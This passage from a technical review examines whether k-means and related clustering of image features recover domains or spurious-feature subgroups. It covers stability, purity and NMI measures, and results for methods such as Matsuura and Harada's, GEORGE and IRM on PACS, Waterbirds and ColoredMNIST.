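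A single example can still get its own cluster if it is extreme enough. By the formula above, isolating one of $n$ examples reduces the k-means error more than halving the widest direction does when the example's distance from the mean exceeds about $0.8s\sqrt{n}$, or 55$s$ for the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. Blanchard, Jaffe and Zhivotovskiy (2025) prove in *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* that this can keep happening however much data we collect. In one of their examples, extreme values are common enough to make the variance infinite. The ideal centres are −2 and 2, but as the sample grows, one centre repeatedly jumps to a distance of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ while the other moves close to 0. They conclude that one extremely small cluster can be a sign that none of the centres is reliable.

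### Clusters where no groups exist

K-means returns K clusters even if the data contain no groups. To tell whether such clusters are reproducible, researchers compare runs from different starting centres, often with the adjusted Rand index (ARI):

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{M - E}$$

$A$ is the number of pairs of examples that share a cluster in both runs. $E$ is the value of $A$ expected by chance, given the cluster sizes. $M$ is the number of pairs that share a cluster in each run, averaged over the two runs. The ARI is 1 when the two runs produce identical clusters and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

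Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, ran k-means on simulated data with 2,000 observations, six variables and no groups. The average ARI between runs was only 0.33 to 0.34 when the variables were independent, but 1.00 when they were correlated and K was 2. Correlation spreads the data out more along one direction than any other, so every run cuts the data in half along that direction. Without such a direction, many different splits reduce the within-cluster variance by nearly the same amount, and the result depends on the starting centres. High stability therefore does not show that the clusters are real groups.

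Pinto and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Six measures of anxiety and related traits from 8,360 students gave two clusters with an ARI of 0.999. One contained students with lower scores on all six measures, and the other those with higher scores. Pinto and colleagues interpret the clusters as two parts of a continuous range. In image features, brightness or object size could produce an equally stable division.

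Starting centres can also matter when real groups exist. In the two-group example, suppose a run has cut the data in half along the Gaussian direction. It can leave this split only if tilting the cut slightly towards the groups lowers the total, which requires $p(1-p)d^2 > s^2$. The groups must therefore be more than 2$s$ apart if they are equal in size, or more than about 4.6$s$ apart if the minority is 5%. Separating the groups is already the better split above 1.6$s$ and 3.7$s$ respectively, so between these thresholds k-means can get stuck at the worse one. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest total.

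This works well with some deep features. Vieira and colleagues used five random seeds with 20 starts each, and all five led to the same two clusters. A large K can make the result less stable. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) clustered learned features of neurons in the mouse visual cortex using a Gaussian mixture model, which is similar to k-means but also fits the shape of each cluster. As the number of clusters rose from 5 to 60, the results became extremely sensitive to the starting point. Retraining the network that produced the features reduced agreement even further. In *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025), however, clusters of short texts were about equally stable for every K above 10, whether the experimenters changed the seed or left out 20% of the texts or of the feature dimensions.

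### Choosing K

The lowest possible total squared distance falls as K rises and reaches zero when every example has its own cluster. The total alone therefore cannot determine K. One way to choose K, the elbow method, is to plot the total against K and pick the point where the decline slows. Inoshita instead chose the K with the highest average silhouette score.

The elbow method and the silhouette score both work when the groups are compact and far apart. On simulated data with five such groups, Pinto and colleagues found a sharp elbow and a silhouette score of 0.82 at K = 5. On random data, the score stayed between 0.12 and 0.135 for every K they tried, so its peak at K = 10 meant little. On simulated measurements of five blood cell types, with two types placed close together, the silhouette score peaked at K = 2 and the elbow suggested K = 4.

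*K\*-Means* (2025) does not require the user to choose K. It splits a cluster only if this shortens the total description of the data, which includes both the clusters and the positions of the points within them. The resulting number of clusters summarises the features efficiently but may not match the number of environments.

### What the quality measures leave out

The silhouette score depends only on distances between features. A split by background and a split by camera type get the same score if they separate the examples equally well, even if only one of them is related to the label. Hofmeyr adds that measures of this kind favour clustering methods with similar objectives. When k-means gets a good silhouette score, it is partly because k-means and the score both reward compact clusters.

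Lowe and colleagues found that clusterings with a higher silhouette score tend to match a dataset's labels better. The correlation held across many networks and datasets, and was stronger after they reduced the features to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. But most of those labels were the classes a classifier would predict. This is a reason for caution in invariant learning, because an invariance penalty cannot use clusters that match the classes.

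Cluster purity measures the match to a chosen attribute directly:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_a n_{k,a}$$

Here $n_{k,a}$ is the number of examples in cluster $k$ whose attribute has the value $a$. Computing purity requires the attribute label of every example, and anyone who had those labels could use them to define groups without clustering. Purity is therefore mostly useful for testing a method on a benchmark with known attributes.

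Purity can also be high for reasons unrelated to finding the attribute. In Waterbirds, a single cluster containing every image has a purity of 74% for the background, because 74% of the images show land. Splitting a cluster can never lower purity, which reaches 100% when each cluster contains one image. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) used an algorithm other than k-means to divide photographs of animals into many small clusters. Nearly every cluster contained a single species, so purity for species was almost perfect, but the clusters also captured other attributes. Within a species, some clusters separated infrared from colour images, and others collected the pictures with snow.

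The ARI can also compare clusters with an attribute, and unlike purity, it falls when k-means splits a group into many small clusters. But with either measure, it is hard to tell which of two correlated attributes the clusters match. If the clusters in Waterbirds matched the class exactly, their purity for the background would still be 95%, and their ARI with the background would be about 0.80. Either figure could suggest that k-means has found the background, so both need to be compared with the same figures for the class.

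Rare groups hardly affect either measure. Clusters that separated landbirds on land, landbirds on water and all the waterbirds would have a purity of 98.8% for the four groups, even though waterbirds on land would have no cluster of their own. Lowe and colleagues recommend checking silhouette scores against a small sample of annotated examples, which could also be used to estimate purity. But the sample would have to be fairly large to cover the rare groups, because 200 random images from Waterbirds would contain, on average, about two waterbirds on land.

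## Do clusters of image style recover the domains that people name?

Some image benchmarks record the source of every picture, so researchers can check whether clusters match real groups. They call the recorded environments domains, such as the four kinds of picture in PACS. In the standard test, researchers train a model on all domains but one, measure its accuracy on the one left out, and repeat this for every domain.

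### Clustering by style statistics

Matsuura and Harada wanted to train for this test without domain labels. They clustered style statistics from early layers, partly to keep k-means from grouping the images by object category. They also avoided late features because adversarial training removes domain information from the network's output.

The statistics come from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. A convolutional layer turns an image into a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that measure how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a colour, appears at each position. Matching the mean and standard deviation of every channel is enough to copy a style fairly well. For channel $c$, with value $x_{chw}$ at row $h$ and column $w$ of an $H \times W$ grid, these are

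$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} x_{chw}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} (x_{chw} - \mu_c)^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Both statistics ignore position. A channel with the values 0, 0, 4 and 4 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2, wherever the two 4s are in the grid. Information about texture and colour therefore survives, while the layout of the picture is lost.

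Each image's feature vector joins the statistics of two layers, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$:

$$z = \{\mu(\phi_1),\ \sigma(\phi_1),\ \mu(\phi_2),\ \sigma(\phi_2)\}$$

Matsuura and Harada used two networks pretrained on ImageNet. They took the activations after the second and third convolutional layers of AlexNet (relu2 and relu3) and the outputs of the first two groups of residual blocks in ResNet-18 (conv2_x and conv3_x). The ResNet-18 layers have 64 and 128 channels, which gives 384 statistics per image. To save computation, they reduced the vectors to 256 dimensions before running k-means.

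They repeated the clustering every epoch, because they expected the style features to improve during training. To keep the cluster numbers consistent, they chose the renumbering $\pi$ that agreed best with the previous epoch:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,d'_i = \pi(c_i)\,]$$

Here $c_i$ is the new cluster of image $i$, $d'_i$ is its cluster number from the previous epoch, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two match. The Kuhn–Munkres algorithm finds the best renumbering without trying every possible one.

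Matsuura and Harada then used the clusters as labels for adversarial training. They added the term $\lambda L_{\text{ent}}$ to the adversarial objective described earlier. Here $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is low when the classifier is confident. Adversarial training tends to produce ambiguous features near the boundary between classes, and this term counteracts that. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0 and reaches 0.99 halfway through training, so the entropy and adversarial terms have little influence at first. Images in small clusters get more weight in the discriminator's loss, because otherwise the discriminator could do well by always predicting the largest cluster.

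### Results on PACS and VLCS

To compare clusters with recorded domains, Matsuura and Harada used normalised mutual information (NMI):

$$\text{NMI}(U,V) = \frac{2\,I(U,V)}{H(U) + H(V)}$$

Here $U$ is an image's cluster and $V$ is its domain. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about a variable, and the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. NMI is 1 when the two groupings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Splitting a domain into several clusters lowers NMI even if no cluster mixes domains. For example, if four equally large domains each split evenly into two clusters, $I$ is 2 bits, $H(U)$ is 3 bits and $H(V)$ is 2 bits, so NMI is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

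In a PACS experiment that left out the paintings, the style clusters had high normalized mutual information (NMI) with the recorded domains and low NMI with the object categories throughout training. The clusters therefore largely recovered the domains that people had named, at least where those domains were styles.

The next table gives average accuracy on PACS with AlexNet and K = 3.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
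|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.25 |
| Full method | 74.38 |
| Recorded domains instead of clusters | 74.08 |
| Plain relu2 outputs instead of style statistics | 72.48 |
| Clustering only once, at the start | 73.59 |
| No adversarial loss | 72.40 |
| No entropy loss | 73.52 |

The clusters did slightly better than the recorded domains, but the 0.3-point difference is too small to rank them. Replacing the style statistics with plain features lowered accuracy far more, to about its level without the adversarial loss. This drop does not quite confirm the concern about object categories, because the plain features came from an early layer and still contained the position of every pattern. Their clusters could have followed the layout of the images instead.

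With ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 78.7% to between 80.9% and 81.8%, depending on K. K = 2 gave the best result and K = 3 the worst, even though every training set contained three domains. Accuracy rose most on sketches, from 65.2% to 72.3% with K = 2, and did not improve on photographs.

VLCS is a harder test for a method based on style. It combines photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people from four older datasets: PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09. These four domains differ in camera and composition rather than medium. For example, Caltech-101 tends to show objects in the centre. Accuracy with AlexNet rose only from 73.4% to between 73.5% and 73.9%, depending on K.

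Matsuura and Harada concluded in 2020 that their method outperformed earlier ones that used domain labels. But they took the earlier methods' results from the original papers, where ordinary training on PACS with AlexNet had scored from 65.3% to 71.5%. Their method gained 2.1 points over its own baseline, while CIDDG and MLDG, which use domain labels, had gained 3.6 and 2.8 points over theirs. *Domain Generalization* (2021), a survey of the field, still called methods without domain labels "scarce and noncompetitive".

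The recorded domain labels were of limited value. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best results. A method can therefore do as well with clusters as with recorded domains only because neither helps much.

### Replacing the recorded domains

A year later, Thopalli, Katoch and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization* that ERM was so hard to beat because the recorded domains were the wrong groups. They tested this with two methods that form their own groups.

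GroupDRO++ runs k-means on the features of the model in training, trains with group DRO for 300 steps, and then clusters again. Group DRO gives each group $k$ a weight $q_k$ that grows with the group's loss. An example with a high loss can therefore have little influence if the rest of its group has a low loss. To soften this effect, GroupDRO++ minimises

$$\sum_{i} q_{g_i}\, \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i} q_{g_i}^{\gamma}\, \ell_i, \qquad \lambda = 0.1, \quad \gamma = 0.3$$

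where $g_i$ is the cluster of example $i$ and $\ell_i$ its loss. If two groups have weights of 0.7 and 0.1, an example in the first counts seven times as much in the first sum but only 1.8 times as much in the second.

DReaME trains an ensemble of three models and uses gradients, not k-means, to assign data to them. In each round, every model takes a trial step on data pooled from all domains. DReaME then draws one validation batch from each domain and assigns each batch to the model with the largest dot product between its gradients on the training data and on the batch. A large dot product means that a step that improves the model on the training data should also improve it on that batch. Each model then learns from the batches assigned to it, and at test time the ensemble averages the three predictions.

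Thopalli and colleagues tested both methods with a ResNet-50 on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. Office-Home shows 65 kinds of object in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
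| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 |
| Group DRO with recorded domains | 84.4 | 76.7 | 66.0 | 43.2 |
| GroupDRO++ | 86.7 | 79.8 | 67.1 | 47.5 |
| DReaME | 87.4 | 79.0 | 69.8 | 48.7 |

Group DRO with recorded domains did worse than ERM on all four benchmarks, while both new methods did better. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, GroupDRO++ reached 86.7% and DReaME 94.6%, compared with 85.2% for ERM with the same data augmentation.

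The gains do not show that either method found the true domains. Thopalli and colleagues found that DReaME had sent PACS images from one domain to different models. Its groups followed partly image style and partly content, and one group contained many pictures of people. GroupDRO++ clusters a classifier's features, which Matsuura and Harada had avoided because they might separate the classes. Clusters that follow class could still help, because group DRO could then give more weight to a difficult class.

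It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new groups, because GroupDRO++ adds a loss term to ordinary group DRO and DReaME benefits from averaging three models. DReaME still needs the recorded domains to draw its validation batches, so it reorganises the given labels instead of doing without them.

Inferred groups can also replace recorded ones on a larger dataset. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on GeoYFCC, which has 1.1 million images from 62 domains. Their method reached 23.4% accuracy using clusters, compared with 23.5% for a similar method using recorded domains and 22.5% for ERM.

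### When the domain labels are wrong

If inferred groups can differ from the recorded domains and still help, any grouping might help. Hong and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation*, tested this on two tasks, outlining the optic disc and cup in retinal photographs from four centres and outlining the prostate in MRI scans from five. They pooled the training images and randomly reassigned the centre labels, keeping the original group sizes. They then retrained Dofe and CDDSA, two methods that use these labels, and tested them on a centre left out of training.

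Hong and Liu measured performance with the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted and true regions match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. On the retina, CDDSA fell from 82.8 to 80.8, which is also the score of a plain segmentation network trained on the pooled data. On the prostate, it fell from 83.5 to 80.6, below the plain network's 82.9. Dofe lost 0.7 points on the retina and 1.8 on the prostate. Each model was trained only once, so Dofe's smaller losses could be due to chance, but CDDSA's are less likely to be.

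These results are compatible with the gains from clustering, because clusters group images that look alike in some way and random labels do not. The harm from random labels also depends on how a method uses them. CDDSA pulls together the style representations of images with the same label and pushes the others apart, so random labels train it to treat similar images as different. In adversarial training, random labels would give the discriminator nothing real to learn, so they should do little harm.

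Hong and Liu do not think the correct centre labels are ideal either. Two images from the same centre were, on average, about as far apart as two from different centres, probably because a centre can use several scanners or protocols. Their method treats every image as a separate domain. When they grouped the styles by centre, the Dice score fell from 84.4 to 83.6 on the retina and from 87.0 to 86.0 on the prostate. But the grouped version also had an extra loss term, so the grouping may not explain the whole difference.

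### Clusters from newer networks

Matsuura and Harada had to construct style features from networks trained to classify. Newer networks learn from captions or by generating images, and their features could separate domains without this step. In *What's in a Latent?*, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) ran k-means on features from six networks. The table covers four of them: ResNet-50, trained to classify ImageNet; CLIP, trained to match images with captions; and the image generators DiT and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each cell gives the NMI with the recorded domains, then with the classes.

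| Benchmark | ResNet-50 | CLIP | DiT | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.08 | 0.82 / 0.08 |
| VLCS | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.15 |
| Office-Home | 0.08 / 0.59 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.22 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.32 | 0.55 / 0.35 |

In the ResNet-50 column, the clusters matched the classes better than the domains on three of the four benchmarks, as Matsuura and Harada feared. The exception is PACS, whose domains are so distinct that even a classifier's features separate them fairly well. Success on PACS is therefore weak evidence that a method will find subtler domains.

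The image generators did best overall, but DiT matched the VLCS domains better, while Stable Diffusion was better at matching the camera locations in Terra Incognita. Using a deeper layer of Stable Diffusion raised its NMI with the VLCS domains from 0.26 to 0.45. Without domain labels, a user would not know which network or layer to choose.

The k-means clusters of CLIP features on VLCS and Terra Incognita matched neither the domains nor the classes. Thomas and Ghadiyaram attribute CLIP's low scores to its focus on the overall context of an image. Scores this close to zero could also mean that a few extreme feature values dominated the distances. The features did contain information about the domains, because a small classifier trained on them with the domain labels identified the domain of 84% of VLCS images and 99.8% of Terra Incognita images.

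Thomas and Ghadiyaram then gave each image's cluster centre to a ResNet-50 classifier as an extra input. DiT clusters raised accuracy on PACS from 83.8% to 87.1%, and Stable Diffusion clusters raised it on Terra Incognita from 47.0% to 51.3%. These gains are probably overestimates, because Thomas and Ghadiyaram used the number of clusters that gave the best accuracy on the test domain. Part of the benefit also came from adding a second network, since DiT's features without clustering gave 1.3 of the 3.3 points on PACS.

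Clusters that matched the domains better sometimes gave lower accuracy. On VLCS, clusters from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, had an NMI of 0.05 with the domains and gave 77.3% accuracy. ResNet-50 clusters had an NMI of 0.22 but gave 76.3%, slightly below ERM's 76.6%.

Li, Khoee and Yu (2025) adapted Matsuura and Harada's approach to CLIP in *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*. They trained a small network to remove class information from CLIP's image features, then used k-means to group the resulting features into three clusters. For each cluster they learned a separate prompt, a set of numbers that replaces words in the text describing a class. To classify a test image, they mixed the prompts, weighting each by the image's similarity to its cluster.

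In Li and colleagues' experiment on Office-Home, this reached 85.1%, compared with 84.5% when the recorded domains replaced the clusters and 82.0% for CLIP without training. But giving all prompts equal weight still reached 85.05%, so it hardly mattered which cluster a test image resembled. *Test-Time Style Shifting* (2023) also found that k-means clusters sometimes worked better than the recorded domains on PACS.

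PACS leaves little room for improvement with such models, since CLIP already scores 96.1% without training and the method of Li and colleagues reached 96.8%. On Terra Incognita, their method scored 47.7%, almost the same as the 47.5% of a single learned prompt without clusters. Some of their prompts worked well on infrared night pictures, while others failed badly. Choosing the best prompt for each image would have added 12 points, but this requires knowing the correct answer.

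### When style depends on class

Matsuura and Harada's method assumes that domains differ mainly in style. They acknowledge that background, location and pose can also distinguish domains, but expect style differences to cause larger shifts. The assumption fits PACS well and VLCS less well.

Adversarial training also needs similar proportions of the labels in every cluster, so for style clusters, style must be nearly independent of class. PACS comes close, because all four styles cover the same seven classes and a picture's medium reveals little about its subject. In Terra Incognita, style and class may be more closely related. If nocturnal animals appear mostly in infrared pictures, style clusters will partly separate the species. This could be one reason DiT's clusters matched the species better than they matched the cameras.

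In Waterbirds, bird type is much more strongly associated with background. Channel statistics might separate forest from water well because they differ in colour and texture, but a cluster of exactly the training images with land backgrounds would be 98% landbirds.

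## Does a classifier's own feature space separate examples by spurious feature?

Matsuura and Harada avoided a classifier's late features because they expected k-means to group them by object category. But a classifier that relies on a spurious feature must encode that feature too. If a network recognises waterbirds mainly by the water behind them, its features must distinguish water from land, and photographs with similar backgrounds may be close together. Seo and colleagues observed such grouping in the features of trained networks and based their weighting scheme on it. Sohoni and colleagues, who developed GEORGE, also gave a reason to expect this grouping.

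### Why unequal accuracy implies some separation

A class can contain unlabelled subgroups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A classifier's prediction depends only on an example's features, so if both subgroups had the same distribution in feature space, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. When its accuracy differs, their feature distributions must differ too, with a larger share of the subgroup with lower accuracy on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

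Sohoni and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large subgroups of one class, which the classifier labels with 90% and 60% accuracy. If we split the class into correctly classified examples and errors, the first subgroup makes up 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% of the correct examples, and the second makes up 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 80% of the errors. The split therefore partly separates the subgroups. It would separate them completely if the accuracies were 100% and 0%.

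In another of their examples, the data have two features, the first of which is spurious. Most of class A lies near (4, 4) and most of class B near (−4, −4). A rare subgroup of class A lies near (−4, 2) and a rare subgroup of class B near (4, −2). As these subgroups become rarer and all the groups become tighter, ERM's decision boundary approaches the line where the two features sum to zero. At (−4, 2) the sum is −2, so ERM assigns the rare subgroup of class A to class B. Group DRO with the true subgroups instead weights the features in the ratio −1 to 4. Both (4, 4) and (−4, 2) then score 12, so both parts of class A are on the correct side.

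The rare subgroup of class A is 6 units from the main part of class B, but 8.2 units from the main part of its own class. Clustering all the data together would therefore tend to put it with class B, whose spurious feature it shares. Clustering class A alone could separate the subgroup from the rest of the class.

The argument from accuracy has two gaps. First, it applies only if accuracy differs between subgroups on the examples to be clustered, which are usually the training examples. A fully trained network classifies every Waterbirds training image correctly, so its training accuracy doesn't differ between subgroups even though its test accuracy does. Second, a difference in accuracy implies only that some boundary partly separates the subgroups. They may not form distinct clusters, and k-means could still split the class along another direction in which the features vary more.

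### How GEORGE looks for subgroups

Before clustering each class, GEORGE reduces the dimensions of the reference model's features. Sohoni and colleagues tried two methods and used the silhouette score to choose between them. UMAP compressed the features to two dimensions, while the "loss component" was a single number measuring how far an example lies on the right or wrong side of the decision boundary.

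The loss component performed best on Waterbirds and CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that using it comes close to "just picking the examples that the original network got wrong". GEORGE's results on these two datasets are therefore better evidence that a network's errors reveal conflicting examples than that its features cluster by background or gender.

For the same two datasets, the reference model was trained with unusually strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. On Waterbirds, the weight decay was 1.0, compared with 0.0001 for the ordinary ERM model. Sohoni and colleagues found that this pushed the examples further apart along the loss component. It probably also helped by keeping the network from memorising the rare images, since memorising them would have removed the difference in training accuracy.

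The clustering algorithm also mattered. The small clusters that k-means missed were often the subgroups with the lowest accuracy, and Gaussian mixtures tended to miss them too. Using more clusters helps only up to a point, because too many break the data into fragments that mean little. On a version of MNIST described below, worst-subgroup accuracy rose from 95.0% with two clusters per class to 96.3% with five, then fell to 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100.

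GEORGE therefore adds clusters selectively:

1. Cluster each class with every K from 2 to 10, and keep the result with the highest average silhouette score.
2. Split each of these clusters into five smaller ones.
3. Accept a smaller cluster only if its silhouette score is higher than the score its points had before the split, and if it contains a minimum number of examples. Leave all other points in their original cluster.

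Sohoni and colleagues used Gaussian mixtures for most experiments because these usually had the best silhouette scores, and used k-means only for pretrained features. They did not apply steps 2 and 3 to the loss component, which the extra splits cut into strange intervals. They therefore did not use the remedy for small clusters on Waterbirds, or on CelebA with ERM features.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses k-means with K = 2, but gives each example a weight when it recomputes the centres. A few examples with large weights can then pull a centre towards themselves, which they could not do in ordinary k-means.

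### How well the clusters matched

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, U-MNIST and ISIC, the collection of skin lesions with coloured patches. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of blond faces are male. In U-MNIST, their version of MNIST, the task is to tell whether a digit is below 5, and the training set is missing 95% of the 8s.

Each subgroup on which ERM did badly was paired with the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that is in the cluster.

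| Subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| CelebA, blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| CelebA, blond men (pretrained features) | 6% | 93% | 68% |
| U-MNIST, digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| ISIC, benign without a patch | 48% | 99% | 59% |
| ISIC, benign but needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |

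The best cluster reached both figures in each pair in every run, except for the 8s (80% of runs) and the biopsied lesions (70%).

On Waterbirds, recall is high but precision is low. A cluster with these figures would contain about a quarter of all waterbirds: about 51 of the 56 on land and roughly 220 on water. Most of its images would have water backgrounds, but waterbirds on land would make up 19% of the cluster, compared with 5% of the class, which is enough to help group DRO.

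Low precision does less harm than low recall when the second model only gives the selected examples more weight. In a single run on Waterbirds reported in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), the detection step flagged about twice as many images as there were conflicting ones, but rebalancing the data with these flags still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. According to the paper, giving extra weight to an image the model already classifies correctly does little harm.

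### How much GEORGE helps

The next table compares performance on the worst subgroup. For ISIC, the figures are AUROC in percent for benign lesions that needed a biopsy. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one.

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 |
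| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 |
| U-MNIST | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| ISIC | 87.5 | 87.6 | 87.5 |

In relative terms, GEORGE cut the worst-subgroup error by 22% on average, while group DRO with the true subgroups cut it by 51%. GEORGE reduced the error on Waterbirds from 36.7% to 23.8%, a cut of 35%. Its cuts were 22% on CelebA, 30% on U-MNIST and about 1% on ISIC.

Part of the remaining gap on Waterbirds comes from choosing when to stop training. Sohoni and colleagues kept the version of the model with the best accuracy on its worst validation cluster. By default, they weighted the validation images to match the training set, in which conflicting images are rare. Without this weighting, the same procedure reached 83.3%, still without group labels on the validation set. Conflicting images made up a larger share of the unweighted validation set, so accuracy on the worst cluster was a better guide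 to when to stop.

On CelebA, the best cluster for blond men was only 14% blond men. With clusters this poor, GEORGE did worse than group DRO using either the two classes or random groups. Clustering features from BiT, an image network pretrained on a very large dataset, raised that share to 93% and worst-subgroup accuracy to 87.3%. Among faces that were not blond, the BiT clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy. The network trained to recognise blond hair apparently kept less usable information about gender than the general-purpose one. On U-MNIST, the classifier's own features worked better, and the BiT clusters never isolated the 8s.

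On ISIC, the clusters matched the true subgroups well but did not improve the classifier. The images without a patch fell into several clusters, which together had a precision above 99% and a recall above 97%. In most runs, the clusters also separated the lesions that had needed a biopsy, a distinction that Sohoni and colleagues had not planned to test. Even with the true subgroups, group DRO did not do noticeably better than ERM. The lesions without a patch may be harder to classify, and regrouping the training data cannot add information that the images lack.

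The clusters can still help measure a problem that training does not fix. On Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy was 97.3% overall, 76.8% in the worst cluster and 63.3% in the worst true subgroup. Someone with the clusters but no group labels would therefore have noticed the problem but underestimated its size.

### Clusters of colour in ColoredMNIST

A network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes too few errors to reveal the conflicting examples. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, suggest using the network's features instead. They trained a network on CelebA to recognise blond hair, reached 95% training accuracy, and ran k-means on the features from its second-to-last layer. The clusters tended to have high purity for attributes such as gender, age and beards. Their method, PRUSC, then removes connections from the trained network to break up these clusters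 and bring images of the same class closer together.

However, high purity is weak evidence that the clusters separate blond faces by gender. Since 94% of blond faces are female, a random selection of them would be about 94% pure for gender, and clusters with high purity could still miss the blond men. This may be why the CelebA clusters look informative in *Out of Spuriousity* while GEORGE struggled to find blond men, though GEORGE also used a different representation.

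ColoredMNIST allows a clearer test. In their paper on annotation-free environments, Le and colleagues trained an ERM model on the pooled training data, where colour matches the label 85% of the time, then ran k-means with K = 8 on the features from its second-to-last layer. The clusters were 99.99% pure by colour and 85.13% pure by class.

The second figure adds almost nothing to the first, because clusters of a single colour would have a class purity of about 85% anyway. If the clusters had followed class, class purity would have been nearly 100% and colour purity about 85%. So in this network, the clusters clearly followed colour.

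The pattern was weaker when colour was a less reliable guide to the label:

| Colour matches label | Purity for colour | Purity for class |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.25% | 90.65% |
| 85% | 99.99% | 85.13% |
| 90% | 100.00% | 87.25% |

In the first row, clusters based on colour alone would have a class purity of about 80%. The actual purity is 90.65%, so the clusters also partly followed the label. Shape matches the label in 75% of examples, which makes it more useful to a network when colour matches the label in only 80%.

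The last row is odd because clusters of a single colour should have a class purity of at least 90% when clusters are weighted by size. Le and colleagues may have taken an unweighted average over the clusters, which would make the percentages only a rough guide to the data as a whole.

### From colour clusters to two environments

A cluster with only one colour cannot serve directly as an environment, because colour does not vary within it. Le and colleagues instead use the clusters to find conflicting examples, where predicting the label from colour gives the wrong answer. In a cluster of red digits, most examples have the label that usually goes with red, and the conflicting examples have the other label.

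The procedure has three steps:

1. In each cluster, select every example from the less common class. Together these form the conflict set.
2. From each cluster, also draw an equal number of examples from the more common class. Add them to the conflict set to form the balanced set.
3. Train with IRM, using the conflict set and the balanced set as the two environments.

The pooled ColoredMNIST frequencies from the first section show why this works. If the clusters are pure in colour, the conflict set contains the 15% of examples whose colour does not match their label. Shape matches the label in 75% of these (11.25 out of 15 percentage points). The added examples all have a matching colour, and shape matches the label in 75% of them too (63.75 out of 85). Colour therefore matches the label in 0% of examples in one environment and 50% in the other, while shape matches in 75% of both. The contrast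 in colour is much larger than in the original environments, where colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of examples.

The accuracies below are for the usual test set, in which most colours are reversed. They are averages over ten runs, except those for EIIL and for IRM with recorded environments, which Le and colleagues took from the original papers. EIIL is Creager and colleagues' method for inferring environments.

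| Training method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM on all training data | 16.9 |
| ERM on the balanced set | 65.7 |
| IRM with recorded environments | 66.9 |
| IRM with the conflict and balanced sets | 68.0 |
| EIIL | 68.4 |
| ERM on grey images | 72.7 |

IRM did about as well with the inferred environments as with the recorded ones, but most of the gain came from balancing the data. ERM on the balanced set accounts for 48.8 of the 51.1 points gained over ERM on all the data, and IRM adds the other 2.3. Once the clusters have identified the conflicting examples, balancing the sample removes most of the benefit of using colour, so an invariance penalty adds little.

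IRM's small contribution seems real. Like the test set, the conflict set reverses the usual colours, so a model could score well by learning the reversed rule. Le and colleagues therefore varied the share of test examples whose colour matches the label from 90% down to 10%. When they trained ERM on the two sets combined, its accuracy rose as the test colours became more reversed, as expected, because colour matches the label in only a third of the combined data. IRM's accuracy stayed nearly constant and was always higher than that of ERM trained on a balanced set made with the true colours.

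Le and colleagues also built two environments by hand, in which colour matched the label 10% and 90% of the time. IRM trained on these reached about 73% accuracy, as high as the network that saw only grey images. IRM scored about five points lower with the inferred environments, even though the clusters had identified colour almost perfectly.

The paper describes this as a first test of the method on one simple dataset with two classes, and leaves weaker correlations, multiple spurious features and more classes to later work.

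### Nearest centres and repeated errors

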